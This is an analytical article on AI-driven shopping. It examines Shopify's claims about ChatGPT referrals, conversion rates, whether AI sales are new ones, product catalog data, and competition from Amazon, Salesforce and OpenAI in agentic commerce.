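On the morning of Black Friday, Finkelstein said sales through AI agents in the Shop app were up about 3.3 times from a year earlier. Ehsan pointed out that this figure covers only that app, so it is separate from the 3.3 times Shopify had reported for all AI orders in the third quarter. Merchants took $7.6 billion on Black Friday, according to Retail Times' *Shopify merchants generated $7.6 billion in global sales this Black Friday* (2026), but Finkelstein didn't say how much came through the app's agents.

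### Forecasts of AI's share

Although Romanoff was sceptical about the growth figures, he predicted in April 2026 that within five years AI would account for up to 10% of what Shopify earns from its fees on merchants' sales. Shopify earns its usual fee on a ChatGPT sale, so 10% of its fees would correspond to very roughly 10% of merchants' sales.

How ambitious the forecast is depends on AI's current share, which Shopify hasn't published. In the third quarter of 2026, AI orders grew 3.3 times from a year earlier while total sales grew about 1.3 times, so AI's share grew roughly 2.5 times. If the share were 0.1% today and kept growing at that pace, it would pass 10% in about five years. Growth that fast rarely lasts five years, so the forecast looks optimistic if the share is 0.1%. If the share is 1%, it would reach 10% in about the same time if AI sales doubled each year and total sales grew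 30%. Doubling each year is slower than any year-over-year growth Shopify has reported for AI orders so far.

Martin Toner, an analyst at ATB Capital Markets, thought it reasonable to expect AI to speed up Shopify's growth, but told Sagan that the company was pushing "a very, very, very large boulder". Adding 1% to the third quarter's sales would have required about $1.2 billion in extra sales, five times what Bain's worldwide average implies AI contributed in total. Hoffmeister said in March that Shopify could keep growing at its recent rates without AI shopping having that kind of effect.

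## Whether AI visitors buy more, and whether the sales are new

A channel that brings a shop few visitors can still be worth having if those visitors buy more often than others. Shopify says visitors from AI assistants buy more often, partly because of its product data. It also says AI brings merchants customers they would not otherwise have reached. These claims need different kinds of evidence, because a shop can count how many of its visitors from ChatGPT buy something, but not how many would have bought the same thing without ChatGPT.

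### Shopify's conversion figures

On Shopify's November 2026 earnings call, Finkelstein said that AI channels sent shoppers to product pages at three times the rate of organic search (unpaid search results) and that "shoppers are converting 64% more often", according to Digital Commerce 360. The 64% is presumably relative to organic search. In that case, if 2% of visits from organic search ended in a purchase, about 3.3% of visits from AI channels would. Shopify hasn't published either conversion rate.

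In the second quarter, half of all AI-referred visits landed on a product page, which Shopify said was 2.5 times the share for traditional search. That puts search at about 20%. Someone who lands on the page for a particular dog harness is probably closer to buying than someone who lands on the shop's homepage or its article about training puppies, so some of the 64% may come from where the links lead. Taking people to the right page is useful in itself, but to find out whether AI visitors are keener buyers, Shopify would have to compare them with search visitors who landed on the same pages.

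### Adobe's retail data

Adobe, whose analytics software tracks visits to US retail sites, also finds that AI visitors buy more. On Cyber Monday, visits from AI sources were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when the shopper arrives by clicking a link in an AI service.

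A year and a half earlier, AI visitors were much less likely to buy than other visitors. The table combines figures taken directly from Adobe with those reported by Digital Commerce 360 and in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026).

| Period | Conversion rate of AI visits, compared with other visits |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 38% lower |
| August 2025 | 9% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher |
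| March 2026 | 42% higher |
| July 2026 | 60% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher |

Adobe compares AI visits with all other visits, including those from social media, email and paid search, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with Shopify's 64%. But they suggest that the advantage isn't limited to Shopify's merchants.

Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value, so Adobe's figures show roughly how much AI visitors spent per order. In September, AI visits converted 90% better but brought in 83% more revenue per visit, so their orders were about 4% smaller than other visitors'. On Cyber Monday, their orders were about 18% larger. Shopify's AI orders were 14% larger in the second quarter. Whether AI shoppers spend more per order seems to depend on the season and the shops.

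Adobe sells tools that help retailers make their pages readable to AI, so it benefits when retailers think AI traffic is valuable. But it also published the 2025 figures that made AI traffic look poor.

Adobe attributes the improvement partly to growing trust, and reports that 66% of people it surveyed believe AI tools give accurate results. A conversion rate can also change because visits are counted differently. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), a study of one website's logs, found that the share of ChatGPT visits that counted as engaged rose from 49% in January to 90% in May. Most of the increase came in mid-March, when a new policy for filtering out bots took effect. If 500 of a shop's 1,000 AI visits are bots and 20 people buy, removing the bots raises the conversion rate from 2% to 4% with no extra sales. There is no sign that Adobe changed its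 filtering, but neither Adobe nor Shopify has said how much of the traffic it counts is automated.

### The study of 973 websites

Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, found a result less favorable to ChatGPT. They used Google Analytics data from 973 websites worldwide for August 2024 to July 2025, including more than 50,000 purchases by people who had clicked a link in ChatGPT and 164 million purchases through other channels. Their main analysis covered the last six months and adjusted for website, device type and month, so that ChatGPT's results would not be inflated if it sent more people to sites with high purchase rates across all channels.

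After these adjustments, visitors from organic search were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT. Visitors from affiliate sites, which earn a commission for sending shoppers to a seller, were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media were less likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, by 53%. The gap between organic search and ChatGPT was no longer statistically significant in six of the study's twelve robustness checks.

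The study seems to contradict Adobe and Shopify because it covers an earlier period. Its totals for February to July 2025 give about 1.07 purchases per 100 visits from ChatGPT and 1.54 per 100 visits overall, so ChatGPT's rate was 31% lower. Adobe put the gap at 38% in March 2025 and 9% that August, so the two sources agree fairly well about the months they share.

Kaiser and Schulze also found that ChatGPT's conversion rate was rising. In three of their four projections, it moved closer to the rate for organic search over the next 12 months but didn't reach it. If Adobe's and Shopify's figures are roughly right, it caught up sooner than those projections implied.

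The study is still useful for judging Shopify's 64%, because it shows that organic search is a weak baseline. Among the traditional channels, only paid social converted worse. Affiliate visitors converted about 65% better than organic search visitors, almost exactly the advantage Shopify now reports for AI. A reader who clicks through from a review of espresso machines has usually compared some models already, much like a shopper who has just discussed them with ChatGPT. AI visitors may now convert about as well as the visitors merchants already got from review sites.

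In complex-product categories such as vehicles, finance and heavy industry, visitors from ChatGPT converted better than those from organic search, email and several other channels. In Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026), Schulze says that ChatGPT's value for simple purchases was "currently limited". Few Shopify merchants sell industrial machinery, so an average merchant might have seen less benefit than the results for complex products suggest. However, the researchers sorted whole websites into categories, and what counts as a purchase may differ between a finance site and a clothes shop.

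Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data. According to the paper, the company had no role in designing the study or interpreting the results.

### Shoppers who have already decided

A high conversion rate doesn't show that AI persuades people to buy. Shoppers can compare products, read a summary of reviews and rule out the expensive ones within the chat, so those who then click through to a site are more likely to be ready to buy. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of households' browsing, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, though many of those sessions had nothing to do with shopping.

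Suppose 100 people look for a tent on Google, and each visits three shops to compare. Six of them buy one. The shops record 300 visits and six purchases, a conversion rate of 2%. Another 100 people compare tents in ChatGPT and then visit one shop each, and six of them buy. The conversion rate is 6%, although the same number of people bought a tent. This is a selection effect, because some of the visits that would have ended without a purchase are replaced by comparisons in the chat, which shops don't count.

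Selection is probably only part of the explanation. On Cyber Monday, AI visitors viewed 47% more pages per visit than other shoppers and spent 94% more time on the site, according to Adobe. A year earlier they had viewed only 2% more pages. Someone who had already chosen a tent would have little reason to view more pages than someone who was just browsing, so ChatGPT may be sending shops people who are seriously interested but still deciding.

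The comparison with search has another problem, which makes AI look worse. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked visits to 20 large retailers by people who had agreed to share their chatbot conversations and browsing. In the day after an assistant recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store showed no sign of having come through the assistant's link. More than half followed a web search. When people searched just before their first visit, 28% of the searches named the product the assistant had recommended.

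A shopper who hears about a tent from ChatGPT and then types its name into Google counts as a search visitor. If these shoppers are also more likely to buy, they raise the conversion rate for search and shrink the measured advantage of AI visitors. Iannelli and Ai had data on visits but not purchases, so they can't estimate the size of this effect. Both work for Scrunch AI, which sells software to brands that want to appear in chatbots' answers, and they withheld the size of their panel as commercially sensitive. Their result did hold in a separate five-month period.

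### Whether catalog data doubles conversion

Finkelstein has made much the same claim about Shopify Catalog on three earnings calls. According to Digital Commerce 360, he said in May 2026 that traffic from AI searches using Catalog "converts 2x more" than traffic from general AI searches, where the assistant works from scraped and often outdated information. In August, Shopify also gave the reason, saying that products from Catalog appear "complete, accurate, and with the right context when someone is ready to buy". In November, the conversion rate it claimed was again twice as high.

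Better data could plausibly have some effect, because some shoppers will leave when a product turns out to be sold out or more expensive than the assistant said. ChatGPT's catalog channel was open for only the last eight days of the first quarter, so the mix of assistants changed, but the ratio stayed at about two. The gap is therefore less likely to be specific to one assistant.

But Shopify compared two groups of visits that differ in much more than their data, including what people asked. An assistant has good reason to query a product catalog when someone wants to buy a candle. When someone asks how to get wax out of a carpet, the assistant is more likely to read ordinary web pages, and it may link to an article on a candle shop's website. Someone who follows that link probably isn't looking to buy a candle.

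Differences like this could produce the whole gap. Suppose that visits after a shopping question convert at 4% and visits after any other question at 1%, whatever data the assistant used. If shopping questions lead to 90% of catalog visits but only 30% of other visits, catalog visits would convert at 3.7% and the others at 1.9%. That is about a twofold difference, even though the data had no effect.

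The products and merchants may differ too. A catalog search can leave out anything that is sold out, over budget or undeliverable, while scraped results may include all three. Merchants with clear descriptions and full policies may be easier to find in Catalog, and they may also run better shops. Catalog can supply a link that opens the checkout with the item already in the cart, and this shorter route could raise conversion even if the product description were no better than a scraped one. Assistants that use Catalog may also have different users from assistants that don't.

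An experiment could isolate the effect of using catalog data instead of scraped data. The company running an AI assistant would select shopping questions for which it had both a catalog record and a scraped copy of the same products. It would randomly assign each shopper to one source and keep the products, their order and the type of link the same. Shopify would then count purchases per shopper over the next week or two, including purchases by people who came back without clicking the assistant's link.

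Purchases per visit is the wrong measure here because it can rise without any additional sales. If a parent learns from an accurate product record that a car seat is too wide, and so never clicks, the conversion rate goes up because there is one fewer visit without a purchase. The parent still benefits by avoiding a wasted visit to the website.

A second version of the experiment could let the assistant choose products from whichever source it had. This would measure the benefit of finding better matches as well as describing them accurately, which is closer to what Shopify is selling. Randomising shops instead of shoppers would be less reliable. If half the candle shops had good records and half had poor ones, the first group might take orders from the second, and the experiment would then overstate the benefit of giving every shop good records.

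The ChatGPT channel opened in March for US buyers only, so Shopify could use data it already has to compare the change in conversion among US visitors from ChatGPT with the change among, say, British ones. Desktop visits would give a cleaner comparison, because most desktop shoppers went to the merchant's website in a separate tab both before and after the launch. Until Shopify publishes a comparison like this, the twofold gap is weak evidence of how much catalog data helps.

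### What a new buyer adds

Shopify's main evidence that AI brings additional sales is a figure for new buyers. In both the first and second quarters of 2026, the company said new-buyer orders from AI were coming in at nearly twice the rate of other channels. This could mean that new buyers make up nearly twice as large a share of orders from AI as of orders from other channels, or that their orders from AI are growing nearly twice as fast.

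Reports on the Black Friday weekend disagree about new buyers. BetaKit reported that new-buyer orders through AI were growing at twice the rate of other channels, while the Japanese trade site Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026) puts the share of new buyers at about twice that of other channels. The second version is almost certainly right. AI orders rose to 6.6 times their earlier level that weekend, while Shopify's total sales grew 24%. If new-buyer orders through AI had grown only twice as fast as orders elsewhere, by perhaps 50%, nearly all the growth in AI orders would have had to come from existing customers.

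Shopify doesn't appear to have published a definition of "new buyer", but it most likely means someone who hasn't bought from that merchant before. Such a buyer may not add to total sales. Suppose a shopper follows a ChatGPT recommendation and buys a $50 dog harness from a Shopify merchant they haven't bought from before. The merchant records a new buyer and a $50 AI-attributed order. How much the order adds to total sales depends on what the shopper would have done without the recommendation.

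| Without ChatGPT, the shopper would have bought a $50 harness from | Change in the merchant's sales | Change in sales across Shopify | Change in all online sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same merchant, found through Google | None | None | None |
| Another Shopify merchant | +$50 | None | None |
| Amazon | +$50 | +$50 | None |
| A physical pet shop that doesn't use Shopify | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |
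| Nobody | +$50 | +$50 | +$50 |

Even in the last case, the shopper may spend $50 less on something else that month.

The comparison with "other channels" also favors AI, because those channels presumably include marketing emails, which go mostly to people who have already bought from the shop or signed up to its list. Almost any channel that reaches strangers will bring a higher share of new buyers than an average that includes email. A comparison with search alone would be more informative.

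Tracking skews the figure in the same direction. Iannelli and Ai found that people who had not visited a store in the past week used the assistant's link for 27% of their first arrivals there, compared with 12% for recent visitors. Existing customers who take ChatGPT's advice may be more likely to go straight to a shop they know, in which case Shopify would credit their orders to another channel. New buyers would then be overrepresented in the orders it credits to AI.

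### Search visits and small categories

In August, Shopify argued that the 1.3-fold rise in search visits over two years showed that AI was not just taking traffic from search. AI traffic is too small for this to be good evidence. If AI accounts for 1 in every 100 visits and search for 33, and every AI visit replaced a search visit, then search visits would have risen about 1.34-fold without AI, barely more than they did.

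Shopify also gained many merchants over those two years, and each new shop adds search visits. Total search visits could therefore rise even if visits to the average older shop were falling.

The study of 20 retailers gives some support to the claim by Shopify's Finkelstein that AI and search work together. Iannelli and Ai found no detectable drop in how much people searched on the day an assistant recommended something to them. After a recommendation, search visits to the recommended store roughly doubled, from 56 to 110 per 1,000 answers. But some of the growth in search visits may therefore come from AI, and a visit to one store may replace a visit to a competitor.

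Shopify's remaining evidence concerns unusual products. In the second quarter, 75% of AI-attributed orders came from outside its 100 largest product categories, as did nearly three-quarters in the third. Shopify hasn't given the share for all orders, so these figures don't show whether AI shoppers buy more unusual products than other shoppers do. Orders in small categories also don't necessarily go to small merchants, since a large brand can sell a niche product such as reef-safe sunscreen.

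Finkelstein's explanation is that assistants can match several requirements at once, while search engines concentrate on a few keywords. One of his examples was a car seat narrow enough to fit three across in a sedan. A parent with three small children is going to buy car seats anyway, so the maker of the narrow seat takes an existing sale from the maker of a wider one. The parent still benefits from getting a seat that fits, even if total sales don't change.

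Other cases might add sales. Someone who has failed for years to find a harness that fits a French bulldog may have given up looking. If an assistant then finds one, the sale is new, because no other seller would have received the order. Shopify's category figure doesn't distinguish this buyer from the parent.

### The dispute over displacement

Romanoff, the Morningstar analyst, told Sagan in April 2026 that household budgets were tight, so chatbot purchases would probably replace other online purchases and add little. He saw no reason why AI shopping would make online sales grow faster. Rachael Hensley, a Shopify spokesperson, replied that every big shift in how people shop had "grown the commerce pie" and called the platform's early growth "a clear signal".

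The early growth in AI orders doesn't show that the sales are new, because orders would grow just as fast if every one replaced an order that would have come through Google. The history of online shopping is a better argument for new sales, since online shops let people buy things that no local shop stocked. But ChatGPT mostly recommends products that people can already order online, so it has less room to create new sales than the first online shops did.

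In May, Finkelstein said that AI might draw in consumers who had been "laggards" in online shopping, according to EMARKETER's *Shopify expects agentic commerce to lift ecommerce adoption*. The total could then grow as purchases moved from physical shops to the web. But most people who use chatbots to shop probably shop online already. In Forrester's survey, younger adults were much more likely than older ones to look for products in ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze found that ChatGPT's share of traffic was 5.5 times as high on websites with younger visitors, and 3.8 times as high on those that attracted the most technology enthusiasts.

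EMARKETER sets out a scenario in which US online sales reach nearly $2 trillion in 2030, about $200 billion (11.5%) more than in its main forecast. But the scenario assumes that people fully adopt assistants that handle a purchase from start to finish and that AI companies overcome worries about trust and security. It therefore offers little evidence about shoppers who click a link in ChatGPT and pay on a merchant's website.

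Romanoff had no data on displacement either, but his expectation is the more reasonable starting point for online sales as a whole. Even if he is right, Shopify could still be right that AI is good for its merchants as a group. For example, if ChatGPT sends someone to a small pet shop instead of Amazon, online sales stay the same while the pet shop and Shopify both earn more.

OpenAI could test whether ChatGPT's shopping results create new sales by leaving them out of answers for a random group of consenting users. It would then compare everything those users bought over several months, at every shop, with the purchases of users who still saw the results. Iannelli and Ai propose a smaller test, in which an assistant chooses at random which of several suitable products to name. That would show whether a recommendation moves shoppers from one product to another, but not whether they spend more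 altogether. Shopify could use Shop Pay accounts to check whether a merchant's new buyer had previously bought from other Shopify merchants, but not whether that buyer had stopped buying from Amazon.

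## The case that ChatGPT and merchants need Shopify between them

On Shopify's earnings call in May 2026, an analyst asked whether connections like the one with ChatGPT could push the company into the background. According to Dolphin Research, management replied that AI agents connect to Shopify rather than bypass it. When someone buys through ChatGPT, the chat opens a Shopify storefront, and Shopify earns the same as on any other sale in that store.

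The point about money is mostly right. On a $100 order, Shopify's card fee is $3.20 whether the shopper came from ChatGPT or from Google. Brands on Shopify's Agentic plan are the exception, because their ChatGPT sales go through their own payment processors. Another analyst mentioned a partnership between Stripe and Meta and asked what would happen to Shopify's earnings as shoppers paid in new places. Management again gave ChatGPT as its example, which is the easiest case because ChatGPT's shoppers pay on the merchant's own website.

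The worry about the background is slightly misplaced. Most people who buy from Glossier or Skims already have no idea that Shopify is involved, and Shopify has done well anyway. It would suffer if OpenAI and merchants found that they could deal with each other without it. Its executives' case that they can't comes down to four claims:

1. More shopping will begin in AI assistants.
2. Assistants need accurate product data that they can't easily gather themselves.
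3. Merchants and shoppers are better off with the merchant's own checkout.
4. Shopify can supply the data and the checkout more cheaply than each merchant or OpenAI could.

### Where shopping begins

People are asking chatbots about shopping more often. In Brazil, messages about shopping in ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year, according to an OpenAI survey cited in Radar Digital's *Black Friday* (2026). Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports a February 2026 survey in which ChatGPT was the third most-used tool for product searches among online adults in the US and the UK, behind Google and Amazon. In the US, 71% had used Google for this in the past month and 54% had used Amazon.

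Salesforce's *Shopping Insights HQ* went much further, predicting that AI chat agents would bring 20% of all visits to online shops in the 2026 holiday season. Shopify said in August that search brought about a third of its merchants' visits, so a 20% share would make AI about three-fifths as large as search. If Shopify were seeing a share close to that, it would probably have published it by now.

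A better objection is that shoppers may talk to a shop's own AI assistant. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) reports that retailers are putting assistants on their websites because they don't want to leave the conversation to outside chatbots. BigCommerce, a smaller rival of Shopify, now offers one to all its merchants. Salesforce, which sells such assistants, says that retailers with their own grew sales 59% faster over the 2025 holidays than retailers without one. Retailers that built assistants early probably also had more money and better websites, so the assistants may account for little of the difference.

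A shop's own assistant can only help people who already know the shop. Someone who wants groceries can start at Walmart, but a parent who has never heard of the baby-goods shop that sells the narrow car seat has to discover it elsewhere first. Shopify's first claim is therefore more convincing for its typical merchant than for retail as a whole.

### How hard the product data is to gather

Much of Shopify's ambition depends on product data. In November 2025, when people could still pay inside ChatGPT, Finkelstein told investors that anyone looking only at the payment was "missing the bigger picture". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Shopify aimed to "power product discovery for all agents". Four months later, OpenAI dropped payment inside ChatGPT but kept the product data.

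Product data is harder to gather the fresher it has to be. Shopify Catalog covers more than a billion products, and Shopify lets developers store a price for only 10 minutes. To keep prices that fresh by visiting shops' websites, OpenAI would have to load about 1.7 million pages a second.

But ChatGPT needs fresh prices only for the few products it is about to show. OpenAI could find eight suitable car seats in an older copy of the web, then check the price and stock on their pages before answering. Its shopping research feature already reads product pages directly, and by late 2026 some agents could use a shop's pages well enough to fill in the forms and pay. This is a serious problem for Shopify's claim, and it will get worse as models improve.

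Shopify can still reasonably answer that checking eight pages only helps if the right car seat is among them, and that an older copy of the web may not include a seat the shop listed yesterday. Opening pages also takes longer than querying a database, and some retailers don't allow it. Ehsan reported in November that Amazon had blocked AI agents from its site, and that eBay and Kohl's limited or blocked what agents could do.

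OpenAI takes Shopify's data even though it can read product pages itself, which also supports Shopify's case. In May, Shopify's management pointed out that Microsoft uses Catalog too. These choices show that the data is useful, but OpenAI might manage without it. Google is the clearest exception to Shopify's claim. It has collected product listings from retailers for years, and it receives Shopify merchants' data through the sales channel they already used for Google.

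Finkelstein's best figure is that searches using Catalog convert at twice the rate of others, but it isn't conclusive because the two groups of shoppers probably asked for different things. For now, there is good evidence that the companies behind AI assistants want data from Shopify, but it is much less certain that they couldn't gather enough of it themselves.

### Two meanings of the merchant's own checkout

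On Shopify's August earnings call, Finkelstein argued that a checkout looks simple only because the software hides the difficult parts, which include taxes, discounts, pre-orders, bundles and stock. If the baby-goods shop takes 10% off when a customer buys three car seats, can't ship to Hawaii and is taking pre-orders for the black version, any other company taking the order has to apply all those rules correctly. OpenAI's Instant Checkout never supported more than one item per order.

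But a shopper who has never heard of the baby-goods shop might rather pay through ChatGPT, which they use every day, than type a card number into an unfamiliar website. Shopify seems to accept that the merchant's website isn't always the best place to pay, because it offers merchants in-chat checkout in Copilot and Google's assistants.

Shopify responds that its software still works out the total and accepts the order in those cases. Finkelstein described it as a checkout that can "sit underneath any commerce experiences". So "the merchant's own checkout" can mean either the page that the shopper sees or the software underneath. Shopify earns its money from the software and doesn't need the page.

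The case for the software is strong, because something has to apply the merchant's rules and the merchant's system already contains them. The evidence for the page comes largely from Walmart, where shoppers who clicked through to the website bought three times as often as those who could pay in the chat. But Walmart is one of the most familiar shops in America and its customers have accounts there, so an unknown candle shop might get the opposite result.

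Shop Pay narrows the gap for small shops by giving shoppers one familiar way to pay at many of them. Finkelstein said Shop Pay had processed more than $400 billion in sales by June 2026, and that Shopify's network of known buyers included hundreds of millions of people. A shopper who already uses Shop Pay gets much of the convenience of paying in the chat, while the merchant keeps its own page.

### Whether Shopify is the "only platform"

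Shopify is clearly cheaper for a small merchant than the alternatives. The candle shop's owner did nothing and paid nothing extra, whereas even a cheap developer would have charged to build and maintain a product feed. Shopify also gave OpenAI access to millions of merchants through a single connection. Before that, while OpenAI was adding Shopify merchants to Instant Checkout one at a time, only about a dozen were selling through AI assistants, by Finkelstein's count.

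But Shopify competes on price mainly with other companies that sell shop software, which can also connect all their merchants at once. In May, Finkelstein said that Shopify was the only platform that let merchants sell in ChatGPT, Copilot and Google from one system. That overstated Shopify's position even then, because shoppers in ChatGPT paid on merchants' websites and Google's in-chat checkout was open only to selected brands.

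Salesforce then announced much the same thing. It planned to connect its retailers' catalogs directly to ChatGPT in July 2026, and to Google Search and the Gemini app that summer. Retailers would need "no extra software, no third-party tools". They would remain the legal sellers and receive orders in the system they already used.

The announcement doesn't mention Copilot, so Finkelstein's claim may still be true if a platform has to serve all three assistants. But Copilot alone seems a weak reason for a retailer to change its software. Salesforce also claims to be the "only platform" that connects sales to consumers, sales to businesses, shop tills and order management. Almost any software company can truthfully make such a claim if it lists enough features.

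Shopify's advantage is now mostly its size. It has millions of merchants and enrols them by default. IDC's *Is there a play for OpenAI in agentic commerce?* (2026) puts BigCommerce at just over 130,000. An assistant can therefore reach far more small shops through Shopify, although BigCommerce also owns Feedonomics, which prepares product data for Amazon, Google and TikTok.

### Ways into ChatGPT without Shopify

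Large retailers have less need for a company between them and ChatGPT. By the end of March, seven of them (Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair) were sending their product data to ChatGPT through OpenAI's own protocol, according to The Keyword. All seven employ people who can build and maintain a product feed. Only about 6% of North America's 2,000 largest online retailers use Shopify, so most large retailers will reach ChatGPT some other way.

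| Route into ChatGPT | Who supplies the product data | Where the shopper pays | Which sellers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify Catalog | Shopify | The merchant's website | Small and medium-sized merchants, which Shopify enrols by default |
| A direct feed to OpenAI | The retailer | The retailer's website | Retailers with their own technical staff |
| Another platform, such as Salesforce | The platform | The retailer's existing checkout | Larger brands already on that platform |
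| The retailer's own ChatGPT app | The retailer | The retailer's own payment system | Retailers whose customers already have accounts |
| Amazon, in Forrester's scenarios | Amazon | Amazon's button or the seller's website | Potentially almost any seller |

Walmart, Target and Instacart built their own ChatGPT apps. This can make sense for a grocery-delivery company like Instacart, whose customers order often. IDC says it has more than 26 million active customers and handled about 338 million orders in 2025, or roughly 13 per customer. Someone who orders groceries every month will probably take a minute to link an account, but hardly anyone would do that for a shop where they buy one car seat.

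Feeds and apps do little harm to Shopify, because most retailers using them were never its merchants. Amazon may be a bigger threat. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. Within two weeks, OpenAI was pulling back from Instant Checkout and Amazon had begun accepting product feeds for Shop Direct, which shows Amazon's customers products that Amazon doesn't sell.

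Forrester suggested that these events were connected. Shop Direct links to the merchant's website, and for some products a "buy for me" option lets customers have Amazon place the order there. In one of Forrester's scenarios, Instant Checkout returns as an Amazon button inside ChatGPT. In another, merchants feel forced to send Amazon their product data, even if they had always refused to sell there. Amazon would then supply both things that Shopify says only it can supply cheaply.

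Forrester also wrote that the partnership between Shopify and OpenAI "appears to be over", which the opening of the new ChatGPT channel on 24 March showed to be wrong. At the start of December, OpenAI was still sending shoppers to Shopify merchants' own websites. Amazon's decision to block agents from its site also seems inconsistent with the idea that it would become the place where ChatGPT users buy products, although Amazon could make an exception for OpenAI, in which it has invested $50 billion.

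Forrester expected merchants to keep their own pages and checkouts even if Amazon and OpenAI came to dominate. In its scenarios, Shopify would therefore keep its checkout, at least for products Amazon doesn't sell itself, but would lose its role in finding products, the role Finkelstein has said matters most.

### Why OpenAI can't easily become a shop platform

OpenAI could also try to do without any of these companies. Gerry Murray, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argued in March 2026 that OpenAI could neither become a commerce platform nor work well as a middleman. OpenAI's coding tools might produce something like Shopify's software in a few months, but the company would need years to build up millions of product listings, relationships with merchants, and records of purchases and deliveries.

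Murray said that OpenAI would have to own or control at least one of three assets: the sellers and their stock, the customers and their purchase histories, or a stream of data from products that people buy often. He suggested buying them, and named Instacart, BigCommerce and the marketing-software company Klaviyo as the most useful targets. He considered Shopify too big to acquire.

The argument about time is convincing. Merchants choose shop software partly for how it handles returns, tax and warehouse stock, and OpenAI had struggled with carts that held more than one item. Murray also noted that companies such as Walmart and Amazon can add AI to their shops more easily than OpenAI can add shopping.

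Murray's conclusion that OpenAI must own one of these assets is less convincing. Six days after the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it was getting product data from Shopify and large retailers without buying any of them. That gives it what it needs to recommend products, at least while those companies keep sending the data. The article also offers only limited support for the argument that OpenAI needs Shopify. If OpenAI can't build a platform, it needs companies that have one, but Murray thought buying BigCommerce would give it the "product data pipes".

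### What OpenAI gives up and what it keeps

OpenAI gave up its 4% fee on sales, which was probably not worth much. If AI assistants account for the same share of Shopify's sales as Bain estimates for agentic purchases worldwide, they brought Shopify's merchants about $240 million in sales in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of those sales had come through ChatGPT, the fee would have been less than $10 million. If the share were 3% instead, the fee would have been about $143 million.

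In return, OpenAI avoided running a checkout and kept control of what ChatGPT shows, which can change quickly. Yesilyurt (2026), in *ChatGPT is giving out Black Friday coupon codes*, found that on the Black Friday questions he follows, the share of product answers with a "deal card" rose from about 3% to 16% over four weeks before Black Friday. The cards carry labels such as "Best overall deal", and some include a coupon code and a button that goes straight to the store. ChatGPT's rows of product pictures had become about half as common since mid-October.

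Websites that collect coupon codes used to earn a commission for sending shoppers to the store. Like Shopify, they stood between shoppers and merchants, but ChatGPT now does their work for the shopper directly, and OpenAI didn't need their permission. Shopify is in a stronger position because it runs the shop as well as supplying information about it. Its role in helping shoppers find products most resembles what the coupon sites did.

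OpenAI can also sell advertising. In the first quarter of 2026, Shopify added ChatGPT to Shop Campaigns, its advertising service for merchants, according to Dolphin Research. Shopify's management said campaigns brought some small merchants about a quarter of their sales, though that figure covers every place the ads run. In September, Shopify became OpenAI's first e-commerce partner for ads in ChatGPT.

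Ads could easily cost a merchant more than the old fee. OpenAI would have charged $4 on a $100 order, and only when somebody bought. If, hypothetically, a click on an ad costs $1 and 3% of those who click buy something, each order costs the merchant about $33. To match the old fee at that conversion rate, a click would have to cost 12 cents. Merchants don't have to advertise, since ChatGPT's product results are free and OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from them. But if enough competitors buy ads, a merchant may feel it has to buy them too.

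### What merchants and Shopify risk

Merchants get a new way to be found without paying a new fee on sales, but they depend on two companies, neither of which controls the whole system. When the motorcycle-parts shop vanished from ChatGPT's shopping results, its owner struggled to find anyone who would investigate. A large retailer with its own product feed at least knows what data it sent.

Shopify risks very little of its current income. Jeff Hoffmeister, its finance chief, said in March that its growth doesn't depend on AI shopping, according to Sagan. The same month, Oppenheimer's Ken Wong told clients not to expect "any financial headwinds" from OpenAI's retreat, according to *Shopify Still Bullish on Agentic Commerce After OpenAI Steps Back* (Marchese, 2026).

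Shopify also doesn't have to guess which assistant will win. Meta's personal agent, Muse, overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store 10 days after its launch in September, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). Digital Commerce 360 reported that by November, Shopify was working with Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet and xAI's Grok Bot. Such rivals are a bigger threat to OpenAI than to Shopify. IDC's Murray thought a version of Apple's Siri built on Google's Gemini could be extremely difficult to displace, because it would already be on people's phones.

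Shopify could keep growing as Hoffmeister expects even if AI shopping came to nothing, but its share price could fall. The shares rose 6.28% on Black Friday after Finkelstein talked up sales through AI agents, though he also gave strong overall sales figures that day, so the agents may not explain the rise. The shares then stood at about 139 times the past year's earnings, and Ehsan argued that investors had already priced in Shopify winning the channel.

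OpenAI and Shopify could each manage fairly well without the other. ChatGPT would lose fresh data on many small shops and fall back on web pages and large retailers' feeds. Shopify would lose a channel that its president calls small. Small merchants have the strongest case for needing Shopify as an intermediary because they would have the fewest alternatives. Most of them can't build a feed, and very few could persuade anyone to use their app.

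### When an agent places the order

In delegated purchasing, an AI agent uses the checkout on the shopper's behalf. Shopify first saw shoppers try this in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finkelstein. He called the following Black Friday the first in which agentic shopping played "a real role".

*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same weekend in 2025, so agents would have accounted for only about $1 in every $2,000. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called shopping through agents "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who tried it seemed to come back.

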